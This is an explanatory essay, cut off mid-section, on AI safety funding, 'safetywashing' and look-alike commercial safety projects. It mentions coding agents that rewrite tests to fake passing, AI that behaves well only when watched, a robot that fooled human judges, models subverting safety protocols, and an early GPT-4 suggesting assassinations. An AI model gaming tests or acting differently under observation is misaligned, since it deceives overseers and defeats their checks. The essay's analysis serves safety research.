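# Commercial "AI safety" projects that do not reduce existential risk, and the danger they pose to a young field

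## The argument and the field it concerns

AI safety is a field of research, policy work and grantmaking aimed at preventing harm from artificial intelligence. Some people in the field want to lower existential risk from AI, the chance that it causes human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Others want AI products to behave well enough for people to buy them and rely on them. Critics of some commercial projects argue that these projects raise money by appealing to fears of extinction, spend it on improving products, and crowd out work that a young field needs.

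### Existential safety and product quality

Researchers disagree about how AI could do damage on that scale. Campos and Schiff's survey of donors and organisations, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, lists AI-enabled attacks on physical and financial infrastructure, biological weapons, cyber warfare, the manipulation of people, and rogue AI systems. In *ARCHES*, a report written with David Krueger, the AI researcher Andrew Critch calls AI "prepotent" if it transforms the world and people, even acting together, could not switch it off or could do so only with great difficulty. Critch holds that a system could be prepotent, and pose a substantial existential risk, without matching human intelligence.

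Existential safety work aims to lower existential risk, and much of it is technical. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, designs safety protocols meant to keep working even if the AI model tries to subvert them. Other projects study controls built into AI chips, measure what new models can do, or train people to enter the field. All of these are examples in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an appeal to donors by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of such work.

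Improving a product is different from reducing existential risk, even when the methods are the same. Suppose a bank's chatbot quotes interest rates that do not exist. The bank loses money and customers, so it will pay a supplier to fix the fault, and it can see within weeks whether the fix worked. No buyer has the same incentive and feedback when the risk is extinction. The loss would fall on everyone, including people who never bought the system, and no buyer would survive to demand a fix. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch argues that existential catastrophe is most likely to come about through externalities. He also distinguishes the problems of alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) that industry will solve for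 commercial reasons from those that it will not.

In *AI alignment topics*, Paul Christiano made a similar distinction part of the terms of a funding round. He asked for "differential progress", meaning work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general. He wanted this work to focus on irreversible effects on society's course, leaving short-term problems to others. The comparison with general progress matters because safety research can also add to capabilities, the things an AI system can do whether or not it is safe. A project that made AI slightly safer but much more capable would not meet this criterion.

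A project's topic does not determine which aim it serves. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* for an academic audience. He later explained that many academics would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. After that paper, he and a co-author covered many of the same research areas in terms of existential risk. The same study can therefore be honestly described as ordinary engineering in one document and as protection against extinction in another.

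### Who pays, and what they want back

Philanthropists make grants to reduce risk and take no profit from them, so a grant can pay for work that will never have a customer, such as a policy paper or a test that anyone may use for free. But philanthropists lack the feedback that a business gets from sales. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has to judge its grants by other means. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking writes that moving money is not the goal and that the organisation will keep refusing many proposals, including good ones.

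Venture investors want their share of a company to become worth many times what they paid for it, so a company that takes their money eventually needs a product and paying customers, whatever drew its founders to AI safety. The sums can far exceed anything in philanthropy. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, lists $25 million in venture capital for Conjecture, a company founded in 2022 with a team working on AI safety, and over $7 billion for Anthropic, which builds frontier AI models and studies their safety.

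Governments mostly fund their own bodies or research that answers a published call, and they want results that serve public and national purposes. In 2023 the British government put £100 million into a taskforce whose remit included communication about AI risk, international coordination and regulation. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million over 2023 and 2024, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy, for research into systems that stay reliable in high-stakes settings.

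AI companies also employ their own safety staff. They need models that customers will trust and regulators will accept, so their safety budgets cover both product quality and existential safety, and outsiders have trouble separating the two. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture together spent about $32 million a year on safety (range $19 million to $54 million). The estimate multiplies a guess at the size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubles the result for overheads. The inputs date from about 2023 and give Anthropic 164 employees, so the estimate is now only of historical interest.

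These kinds of funding overlap. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity whose wealth is a large stake in an AI company. Theorem, which builds tools to verify AI-written code, began as a research nonprofit with a grant from Coefficient Giving and is now a startup backed by the accelerator Y Combinator. Coefficient Giving also invests in for-profit companies. By default, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in the companies that the AI policy work it funds would affect.

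### How much philanthropists give

The most recent count is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grantmaking platform Manifund updated on 1 November 2026. It covers 13 funders, and its rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
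| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

Many of these entries are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. The largest entry, for Coefficient Giving, is the most debatable. Coefficient Giving reports committing $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, whereas Manifund reached $409 million by adding up two public grant lists, one of them for global catastrophic risks in general. The figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund is also a little high, since *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* traces only 86 per cent of that fund's money to AI. The data support no estimate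 more precise than "roughly half a billion dollars in 2025". The 2026 column is even less certain, because the OpenAI Foundation had published no list of its AI grantees by November, and its programme includes biological and cyber defence and the effects of AI on young people.

The total leaves out venture investment, government programmes and companies' own staff. More importantly, it counts whatever funders describe as AI safety, so it combines existential safety work with any projects that only resemble it, and nobody has published a breakdown of the two.

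The sum is small compared with funding for other causes. Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, came to about 20 times what AI safety and security received in 2024. AI safety funding is also very new. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which counts only work on risks from advanced AI, cites estimates of $9 million for 2017 and $40 million for 2019. Manifund's database of past grants, described in *Announcing Trace* (2026), records $2.8 billion of AI safety funding going back to 2003, and the amount expected for 2026 alone equals about two-thirds of that. The database is rough. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that the data includes guesses for funders that do not report.

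So far, most of the money has come from people who know the field. According to the July 2026 edition of the bulletin, all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been giving for a long time, and AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors, though Coefficient Giving is preparing for a wave of them.

### The argument in five steps

The worry about commercial projects seems to have no single founding text. Its parts circulate separately, and put together they run as follows.

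1. Some projects funded as AI safety make AI more usable or more saleable without reducing existential risk. "Look-alike projects" is a convenient name for them. The name describes a project's effect, and the founders may be perfectly sincere. Safetywashing, by contrast, means misleadingly presenting a company, product or result as more helpful to AI safety than it is.

2. New funders and the public cannot tell look-alike projects from useful ones. Success in existential safety is a catastrophe that fails to happen. Campos and Schiff point out that some of the dangers may only show themselves in the future, which limits what anyone can learn now about which strategies work. Expert advice is scarce too. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post of May 2026 from Coefficient Giving's staff, describes most of the capital that donors hope to deploy as waiting on a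 tiny number of advisers who can vet a project.

3. Look-alike projects attract newcomers more easily. They can show customers, revenue and a demonstration that works this afternoon. Newcomers are likely to hold free-floating funding, which is money or goodwill that its owner has committed to "AI safety" by name before being able to judge which projects serve it. A visible result is the easiest thing for such a person to go by, and an investor can hope for a profit besides.

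4. In a young field, whatever absorbs the first money shapes standards, hiring and the public meaning of "safety". Christiano has voiced a worry about the last of these. If companies hold up extremely cautious chatbots as successes of alignment, people whom the chatbots annoy may come to think that alignment means "making AI systems inoffensive", and turn against it. Stephen Casper, in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, quotes the passage and agrees with it, although he denies that near-term and existential work form separate compartments.

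5. So the field reduces less risk than it would have done. The loss consists of displacement: money, people or attention that would otherwise have gone to useful work.

The argument depends on displacement more than the list suggests. If a venture investor would otherwise have funded food delivery, existential safety loses nothing directly when they fund a chatbot-monitoring company instead. The conclusion requires either a donor who would have given to something useful, or some indirect harm, such as a talented researcher taking the better-paid job or a minister deciding that the problem is in hand. The separate claim about standards and hiring implies that a bad year of grants harms the field beyond the loss of that year's money, because the people and habits the grants paid for remain after the money has run out.

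### Evidence and views of the risk

The claims that look-alike projects appeal more to newcomers (step 3) and that early money has a lasting effect (step 4) are empirical. One could test the first by comparing the projects that first-time donors choose with those chosen by informed funders, who can judge for themselves whether a project would reduce existential risk. One could test the second by looking at older fields and at this field's own beginnings. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. Campos and Schiff find that concepts these two small organisations promoted, including "alignment", are still in daily use.

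Step 1, the claim that look-alike projects exist, can only partly be checked against records. Sales figures can show that a tool made AI products easier to sell, but whether it also lowered existential risk depends on how one expects a catastrophe to happen. Campos and Schiff write that the two founding organisations thought it extremely hard to align AI of human-level generality with human values. The organisations also thought progress was likely to accelerate sharply at some point. Someone who shares these views has reason to doubt that fixes to today's products will carry over to the systems that pose existential risk, and will consider many projects look-alikes. Someone who expects gradual progress, with later failures resembling present ones, will consider many of the same projects useful. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch rated whole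 areas of AI research by how much they might help. He presented the ratings as his own views, and nobody has a measurement to check them against.

The claim that newcomers cannot tell the difference (step 2) has the same problem. An experiment could easily show that new donors and experienced grantmakers pick different projects. But showing that the new donors picked wrongly requires a standard for the right choices, and that standard depends on someone's view of the risk.

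The conclusion (step 5) depends on how large the risk is and, again, on displacement, meaning where the money and people would otherwise have gone. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe near zero could accept every claim about donors, hiring and public opinion and still see very little harm in the result.

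## What counts as a project of this kind

A project counts as a look-alike only if people fund or promote it as AI safety, its main effect is to make AI more usable or saleable, and it does not reduce existential risk. A company that sells chatbot software and never mentions safety is not a look-alike. Neither is a research group that tries to prevent a catastrophe but produces nothing useful.

People use "AI safety" to mean different things, so it matters what a project's funder understands by it. The worry is about money and goodwill that people have committed to preventing a catastrophe. One test is whether the funder would still have paid if the founder had said plainly that the project had no bearing on human extinction.

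"Main effect" is harder to define. Much useful safety research also improves products, and a determined founder can argue that almost any improvement in AI bears on extinction. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, suggest that governments and foundations favour the alignment work with the highest ratio of large-scale risk reduction to added usefulness. Companies already have strong reasons to make AI useful, so public money spent on usefulness may only replace work they would have done anyway. This advice still leaves room for projects that add usefulness, because a funder with a large budget will run out of high-ratio projects and move on to others. A look-alike is at the bottom of this scale, since it adds plenty of usefulness and doesn't reduce risk. A project slightly higher up is a poor use of money, but calling it a look-alike would be an exaggeration.

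### Why the founder's intentions do not matter

A donor cannot observe a founder's motives, and the money is gone whatever they were. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) describes how other research comes to pass for safety work. Some companies present ordinary progress in capabilities as safety progress to improve their image, and some researchers word their grant applications to suit the grantmaker. It can also happen without anyone lying, because people tend to assume that anything a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes must be safety research.

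When Adam Scholl proposed the word "safetywashing" in a July 2022 post, he allowed that some of the people involved may be sincere. He modeled the word on greenwashing and began with a flagrant example, a two-acre butterfly preserve in California owned by the oil company Chevron. Chevron reportedly spent little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist, but warned that the claim about spending came from a book unlikely to be fair to Chevron. His milder example was the signs in hotels that ask guests to reuse their towels, which saves the hotels money. Scholl guessed that the signs help the environment a little on balance, and he was sure that some of the people who put them up earnestly care about it. He also suspected that hotels would care less about wasting water if utilities cost less.

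Look-alike projects can do good, though by definition they don't reduce existential risk. For example, a filter that stops a bank's chatbot from inventing interest rates helps the bank's customers. The complaint is that the money came from a funder who wanted to reduce existential risk.

### Washing, fraud and honest work on present harms

Ethics washing, a version of greenwashing in the AI industry, predates concern about safetywashing. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes it as using ethics to build a reputation while product plans and release dates determine what the company does. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) adds that companies do this to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulations that would require real concessions. Ethics washing in this sense protects an existing business, whereas a look-alike project is often a new business seeking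 its first funding, and its founders may strongly favour regulation.

Safetywashing is closer, but a company can safetywash work that does reduce existential risk, by exaggerating how much. The founder of a look-alike can also describe the product accurately and leave the donor to draw the wrong conclusion. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives an example of a look-alike that is also safetywashed. A developer improves a model's reasoning, then advertises the result as better adherence to human values, on the grounds that humans prefer correct reasoning.

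Lizka Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, lists some less obvious methods. A company might choose whichever approach to safety is most convenient for it. It might use "safety" to mean that its product is unbiased and inoffensive. Or it might set up a safety team and show it to journalists, but give it little power. Vaintrob is partly concerned about incentives, since a company that can win approval with a label has less reason to do the expensive work of making its systems safe.

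Every factual statement in a look-alike's pitch can be true, whereas fraud involves false ones, such as invented customers or test results. This makes look-alikes harder to deal with in one way, because an auditor can check a customer list but cannot check whether a product makes extinction less likely.

A project that works honestly on present harms is not a look-alike, even if it calls its work AI safety. An example is a team that tests hiring software for racial bias, says that this is what it does, and takes money from people who want less bias. Many academics would say that the team is right to call this AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that any research project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to the field. They argue that the boundaries of a discipline affect who counts as an expert and whom politicians listen to, so a definition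 limited to future catastrophes pushes aside work on bias, privacy and misinformation that could prevent a good deal of harm.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a review of 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, meaning inputs that are corrupted or far from the usual range. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh fear that equating AI safety with preventing extinction will exclude researchers who doubt the extinction arguments and make them resist safety measures in general. The review cannot show how the whole field divides its effort, because search terms such as "robust" favour ordinary engineering, and it left out most preprints and all the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. But it does show that the broad use of "AI safety" is common in academic journals,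 so a founder who applies the term to a bias-testing tool uses it in an established sense. A donor who takes the term to mean reducing existential risk may then fund the tool through a misunderstanding.

### Christiano's distinction between alignment and its applications

The word "alignment" causes similar trouble. Ren and colleagues report a complaint that much of what researchers call alignment is "business alignment", which means satisfying people's preferences about tasks such as code completion and copy editing. They consider this one of several unreliable intuitive arguments, and prefer to measure how closely safety tests track capabilities. According to a critique in Reboot, chatbots such as Claude are products that need to please customers, which raises the question of whether the methods used on them are suited to averting a catastrophe.

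Paul Christiano addressed the confusion in a 2022 post, *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications*. He treats alignment as a technical problem. A developer that had solved it could decide whether its chatbot wrote sexual material or gave opinions on current politics. Other developers could decide differently, customers could choose between them, and legislators could set limits. Christiano has views on these decisions but does not consider them his business as an alignment researcher. He wants instead to influence whether developers deploy systems with a significant risk of killing everyone. He put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe at around 10–20 per cent.

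So a project can use alignment techniques without making progress on alignment, if it only implements a company's policy on what a chatbot may say. Christiano did not dismiss work on present systems, though. Chatbots already make up facts and defend them when challenged, so researchers can experiment on this behavior. He expected honesty to become harder to achieve and more important once AI systems make claims people cannot verify.

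Casper shared Christiano's worry about a public backlash but wanted much more emphasis on how such work connects to existential risk. He argued that making self-driving cars safe would require better methods for reliability and anomaly detection, and that laws against discriminatory AI would create rules and institutions that could later obstruct the release of dangerous systems. He also thought that safety researchers were alienating potential allies by dismissing their work, and that this was a far bigger source of backlash than inoffensive chatbots.

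Christiano replied with an example from his own research on anomaly detection. He did not want readers to think he meant the kind that prevents car crashes. One of his main targets was an AI system that understands when people are evaluating it and behaves differently once it believes it is free to act. Self-driving cars have more pressing problems than that, so a reader with cars in mind would judge the research by the wrong standard. Christiano said he would feel he had won that reader's enthusiasm somewhat dishonestly. Casper doubted that a tool could be good at finding hidden misalignment and useless for finding ordinary faults.

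If Casper is right about the tools, fewer projects merely resemble existential safety work than critics suppose, because most serious work on reliability will produce something that researchers can reuse. But someone still has to reuse it, so a company that keeps its methods secret, or tunes them to one customer's data, may contribute nothing to existential safety even if the problem it works on is relevant.

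### Four hard cases

The bank whose chatbot invents interest rates might buy a filter that screens customers' questions and the model's answers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count content filters as safety work, listing them among ways to reduce harm from AI systems already in use. The filter protects one bank and leaves the underlying model unchanged for everyone else. Its supplier is probably a look-alike if it raised its money from a donor worried about extinction, but not if it raised the money as a maker of compliance software.

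The answer might be different if the supplier also sold its filter to the developers of the most powerful models, to block requests for help with biological weapons. Guest and colleagues would count this as reducing a large-scale risk. But the project would probably still not have qualified for Christiano's funding round, which excluded the risk of AI "interacting with other technologies that pose an existential risk". Informed funders can evidently disagree about their goals as well as about which projects serve them.

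A tool that stops coding agents from faking test results is harder to classify. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, can make a program pass its tests without making it work, for instance by rewriting the tests. Software companies will pay to prevent this. But it is also a small example of what alignment researchers fear more capable systems will do, which is pursue a high score at the expense of the goal. In the comments on his 2022 post, Christiano said he would assess a model capable enough to take over by measuring whether it ever shifted abruptly to new ways of gaming its reward. If it reliably did not, he would be more confident that it was safe.

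A tool that helped researchers make that measurement could therefore reduce existential risk. A cheaper tool might compare the test files before and after the agent's work and flag any changes. Customers might like it just as much, but researchers would learn little from it. Whether the project is a look-alike depends on how the tool works, whether it would still work on a more capable agent, and whether anyone outside the company learns from the results. The one-line description a donor is likely to see doesn't include any of this.

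Safety teams inside AI companies have divided the field for years. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) compared the situation to a world in which oil companies and environmental activists belonged to the same "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. At the time, two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, also the two biggest companies advancing capabilities. The usual defence is that the people who build aeroplanes should also stop them from crashing. This will not satisfy someone who thinks that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligent system and that the best hope is to delay it. To them, a safety team that helps the company release its next model makes things worse.

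A whole team is probably too large to classify, because some members may adjust which questions a consumer chatbot refuses while others study whether models deceive their overseers. Adjusting refusals is mostly product work, but it becomes a look-alike if the company uses it to attract recruits and goodwill from people worried about extinction. Since the company pays the salaries, any loss to existential safety comes from diverting those people and that goodwill, and seldom from diverting donations. Vaintrob's remark about teams with little power suggests also asking whether the team has ever been able to delay a release.

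Finally, a founder might sincerely believe that AI assistants will absorb human values if they learn from millions of customers' corrections. If she builds an assistant that sells well but only learns to please people, her company is still a look-alike. Scholl's AI example may be a case like this. A start-up he did not name planned to train models to use every software interface in the world, and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood it, this was partly because the work would collect feedback about people's preferences. He guessed that the project did more harm than good, but said that he had spoken to nobody at the company and might be missing something.

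His caution is appropriate, because research often rests on theories that turn out to be wrong, and nobody can know in advance which ones. A funder has to rely on a forecast, which may be reasonable even if the project later proves to be a look-alike. Customers make the mistake harder to discover. When a pure research project fails, its grant runs out and someone asks what it achieved, but the founder with the popular assistant can keep going for years on her revenue and may take it as evidence that the theory was right.

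### The objection that the label is a weapon

All of these judgements assume that someone can tell what reduces existential risk, which a commenter on Vaintrob's post denied. The commenter wrote that we can measure a company's carbon emissions or look at its treatment of animals, but we do not know the correct approach to AI safety, so it is very hard to say objectively that a company is doing it wrong. The commenter also objected to treating unbiased and inoffensive AI as a lesser kind of safety, since anyone who wants harmless AI in the future has good reason to make it harmless now. The commenter feared that people would use the term "safety-washing" as a bludgeon against anyone with a different opinion about the best approach.

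Vaintrob accepted much of this. She did not want to give people bludgeons, but she doubted that the right approach to humane farming or the climate was as well known as the commenter implied. She described three hypothetical people working on sexism in AI. The first wants to stop AI from killing everyone and is using sexist outputs as practice. The second thinks sexism is important, which Vaintrob called very good but very different from reducing existential risk. The third finds AI safety too difficult, so they work on sexism, which they know how to address, and call it safety. Vaintrob expected only the third to cause confusion and possibly harm.

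The commenter responded by describing a fourth person, who has studied the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, finds them flimsy, and works on the damage that existing and near-future systems could do. This was the commenter's own position. Such a researcher is making AI safer in the ordinary sense, and it would be unfair to accuse them of safetywashing. The definition of a look-alike correctly excludes their project as long as they are open about their views, because a donor who knows those views is not mistaken about what the project is.

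The commenter's fear has a precedent. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2022) describes how, among some scholars and policymakers, criticism of technology companies' empty talk about ethics turned into contempt for ethics itself. Accusations of "safetywashing" could likewise turn into contempt for AI safety, and people already use the term very broadly. An unfinished draft, *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, applies it to an entire intergovernmental meeting, the Paris AI Action Summit, partly because the summit's statement gave safety a single paragraph under the heading of "trust and safety". That may be a fair criticism of the summit, but it has little to do with whether a particular project reduces risk.

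Even specialists with similar concerns disagree about particular projects. When Guest and colleagues gave examples of alignment work that they thought especially good at reducing risk, some of their reviewers disputed the choices. So the objection holds against anyone who treats "look-alike" as a plain fact about a project. It is much weaker against the other parts of the definition, because a donor can read what the founders promised and find out who buys the product and why. A critic who calls a project a look-alike can at least name the assumption behind that judgment, for example that fixes to present systems will not carry over to much more capable ones. The founder can then dispute the assumption, which is more useful than disputing the label.

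Clearer vocabulary would also prevent some of these quarrels. Vaintrob suggested more specific terms such as "existential safety", and the commenter liked the idea. In *All of Andrew Critch's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum comments, Critch says he had been pushing for "AI x-risk" and "AI x-safety" for about five years, in place of "long-term" risk and safety. He recommends "large scale risk" for audiences who do not know the jargon. "Long-term" is a poor substitute because it implies that the danger is far off and not urgent.

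A new name would not satisfy Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who oppose any separate discipline that deals only with existential risk from advanced AI. Still, a donor who wants to prevent extinction needs some way to say so, and can do so without claiming that bias and privacy are unimportant or belong to another field. A look-alike's founder can write "existential safety" on an application as easily as "AI safety", but the narrower term helps because it commits the founder to a claim about catastrophe that the donor can ask them to explain.

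## When making AI more usable also makes it safer

The founder of a company that monitors coding agents might tell a donor that its product makes a catastrophe less likely because its methods will carry over to stronger systems. Whether they will depends on the method. A technique that changes what an agent is trying to do might still work on a much more capable agent, but a list of forbidden file changes fails as soon as an agent finds a change that isn't on it.

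The founder could also argue that a company monitoring agents at hundreds of firms may see rare misbehaviour that a laboratory would miss. If the company publishes what it sees, researchers can study a new failure while the damage is still small. Guest and colleagues list anomaly detection (noticing when an AI system behaves in a novel way) among the kinds of work that might reduce large-scale risk a lot relative to the usefulness they add. They also list honesty, but warn that some research on it would mainly help models answer everyday questions accurately.

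The donor might not be convinced. Software companies may pay for monitoring without help from donors. They will probably then give agents more work and more access to their systems, which would bring forward any dangers of widespread use. A clean report from the monitor could also persuade managers or regulators that agents are safe, even though the monitor only looks for faults someone has already thought of.

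Existing safety tests make this kind of false reassurance easy. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. It found that 170 tested only for known risks with known triggers, such as a fixed list of harmful prompts, and only two tested for failures that nobody had anticipated. Most reported a pass rate, which ignores how bad each failure would be. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does.

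A system can also pass a test by fooling the people who run it. Guest and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead put its gripper between the object and the camera, so the human judges thought it had succeeded. They also worry about methods that work very well on current systems but stop working on stronger ones. People who have seen such a method succeed may conclude that AI is safe in general and oppose measures that later systems would need.

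### What a donor's money changes

Even a project that clearly reduces risk can be a poor thing to fund, because it might have gone ahead anyway. Additionality is the part of a project's effect that would not have happened without the money in question. A simple formula combines it with the benefits and dangers above:

net effect = (1 − *q*)(*R* − *a*)

Here *q* is the chance that the market would do the work anyway, *R* is the existential risk that the work removes, and *a* is the risk that it adds through faster deployment. If the market would do the work anyway, both the benefit and the harm would occur without the donor, so the formula multiplies both by 1 − *q*.

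Suppose a company's tool stops coding agents from faking test results. It removes 10 units of risk, where one unit is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, and adds 4 by speeding up deployment, so *R* − *a* is 6. If software firms are desperate for such a tool, *q* might be 0.9, and the donation reduces risk by 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 units. If the tool deals with failures that customers have not yet met, *q* might be 0.2, and the same donation reduces risk by 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 units. But if faster deployment adds 16 units instead of 4, *R* − *a* is −6 and the donation increases risk.

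| Risk added by faster deployment | Effect if *q* = 0.9 | Effect if *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 4 | risk falls by 0.6 units | risk falls by 4.8 units |
| *a* = 16 | risk rises by 0.6 units | risk rises by 4.8 units |

When *q* is high, the money has little effect, whether positive or negative. A donor who is sure that the market will do the work therefore does not need to settle whether *R* is bigger than *a*, but one who thinks that *q* is low does.

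The formula is crude, and nobody can measure *R* or *a* precisely. Often the market would do the work later, so the donor has bought a few years of *R* − *a*. The market might also do it differently, for instance by keeping the methods secret, which would lower *R*. The formula leaves out displacement and false reassurance, which a donor would have to subtract separately.

*q* is easier to guess roughly. No customer pays to prevent extinction, and Guest and colleagues add that a developer spending heavily to reduce large-scale risks may fall behind its competitors. So *q* is probably low for work aimed specifically at preventing catastrophe and high for work whose benefits customers can see.

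The look-alike projects that customers badly want are the most likely to speed up deployment, but they are also the most likely to happen without donations. So a donor who funds one has probably wasted the money, but has probably not made the world much more dangerous.

### The relative progress problem

Guest and colleagues use the term "relative progress problem" for the danger that alignment work will advance capabilities more than safeguards. They assume that more capable systems are more likely to have dangerous abilities, so society should want safeguards to advance faster than capabilities. An alignment project could therefore increase total risk even if it worked as its designers intended.

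The most obvious way for this to happen is by making a model more useful. A more useful model earns more, and its developer can spend the money on training a successor. Its success can also draw in competitors. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly declared a "code red" after the release of ChatGPT and greatly increased its focus on AI products. Researchers can also use a better model to help build the next one.

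Some alignment research also produces ideas that capabilities researchers can use. Interpretability, the study of how trained models work, might one day reveal that a model is deceiving people. It has already helped inspire a way of handling longer inputs, whose inventors wrote that they could not have developed it without interpretability research. Guest and colleagues suspect that such accidental contributions matter little because so many people are trying to improve capabilities on purpose.

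Money meant for alignment can also fund capabilities work that researchers have presented as risk reduction. Guest and colleagues think this is especially likely when a large fund has a broad scope and vague definitions. Finally, anyone who warns that AI could be extremely dangerous also implies that it could be extremely powerful, and some listeners respond by trying to build it. Concern about large-scale risks played some part in the founding of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI.

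Guest and colleagues do not measure these possible mechanisms. They expect alignment work to be very beneficial overall if funders take precautions. They also acknowledge the objection that safety research may be easier later, when more capable systems are available to study and to help with the work. Someone who believes this has less reason to care about the present balance between safeguards and capabilities, though the balance would still matter eventually.

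Making an AI system somewhat safer can do more harm than leaving it alone. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but still too dangerous for society. Suppose a developer gains 10 from releasing a system and loses 100 if there is a catastrophe, so it will release the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 10 per cent. Society gains 20 from the release but loses 2,000 in a catastrophe, so it should want the release only if the chance is below 1 per cent. If the chance is 15 per cent, the developer keeps the system in the laboratory, where it harms nobody. If an alignment team lowers the chance to 5 per cent, the developer releases the system, even though the risk is still too high for society. Lowering the chance further, to 0.5 per cent, would benefit everyone.

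The numbers are invented, but they show why a project's effect depends on what the developer would do without it. Regulation also matters, because a regulator able to block the release at 5 per cent would prevent the harm caused by the first improvement.

### Whether unreliability holds AI back

The size of *a* depends partly on what limits the commercial use of AI. One view is that the main limit is unreliability. A business cannot hand its invoices to an agent that loses one in fifty, and errors build up over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and any error ruins the job, it will complete a 20-step task about 67 per cent of the time. At 99.5 per cent per step, it will complete the task about 90 per cent of the time. A product that makes agents slightly more reliable could therefore open up work that no customer would previously have given to an AI. Ren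 and colleagues report a version of this argument about self-driving cars, which holds that companies have not deployed the cars widely because they are not robust enough, so research on robustness must really be research on capabilities.

The opposing view is that cheaper and more capable models increase sales much more than safety products do. General progress removes many errors by itself, and customers have other reasons to hesitate, such as cost and legal liability. If that is right, a company selling reliability tools speeds up deployment only a little.

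Both views may be right about different faults. Customers notice when an agent loses invoices, and some will not buy it until someone fixes the problem, but they do not notice when an agent behaves well only when it believes someone is watching. Fixing this hidden fault removes no obstacle to sales, so *a* is small, and few customers will pay for the fix, so *q* is low. With visible faults, *a* and *q* tend to rise together, because the more a fault holds back sales, the more fixing it speeds up deployment and the more willing companies are to pay for the fix themselves.

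### Training from human feedback

Training from human feedback shows how hard it is to separate these effects, even in hindsight. People choose which of a model's answers they prefer, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like those. Alignment researchers helped develop the technique, which became a standard part of making chatbots. Guest and colleagues note that it can make a model both better at summarising text and more likely to refuse harmful requests.

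OpenAI used this technique on GPT-4 in two rounds, and the first made the model more dangerous. That round aimed to make the model as helpful as possible, and someone who tested the result reported that it tried to satisfy every request, however deranged. When he posed as an anti-AI radical who wanted to slow progress, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named some of them. The second round was meant to make the model less harmful, and it did. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI ever meant to release the earlier version.

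The case against the technique is that it helped pay for more powerful AI. Guest and colleagues give GPT-4 as an example. Human feedback made the model more useful, so customers were probably willing to pay more for it, which gave OpenAI more to spend on later models. In the technique's defence, they say it may be most valuable as part of more sophisticated methods. If so, judging it by the chatbots it produced would miss much of its benefit.

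Guest and colleagues also discuss Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which was blatantly misaligned when it was released. Microsoft seems not to have used human feedback to train it, although it could have. Human feedback would apparently have made the chatbot behave better, but Guest and colleagues think its bad behaviour may have been good for the world. It made more people aware of the alignment problem without doing much harm, whereas a polite Bing might have reassured them, even though the method that made it polite would not necessarily work on stronger systems.

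The value of *q* here is a guess. Companies wanted chatbots that followed instructions, so someone would probably have developed this technique or a substitute before long. In that case, the early researchers deserve little credit for safer chatbots and little blame for the boom that followed. They deserve much more of both if they brought the boom forward by several years.

### Safety benchmarks that measure capabilities

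Arguments like these are hard to settle by reasoning, so Ren and colleagues used measurements to test whether models do better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable.

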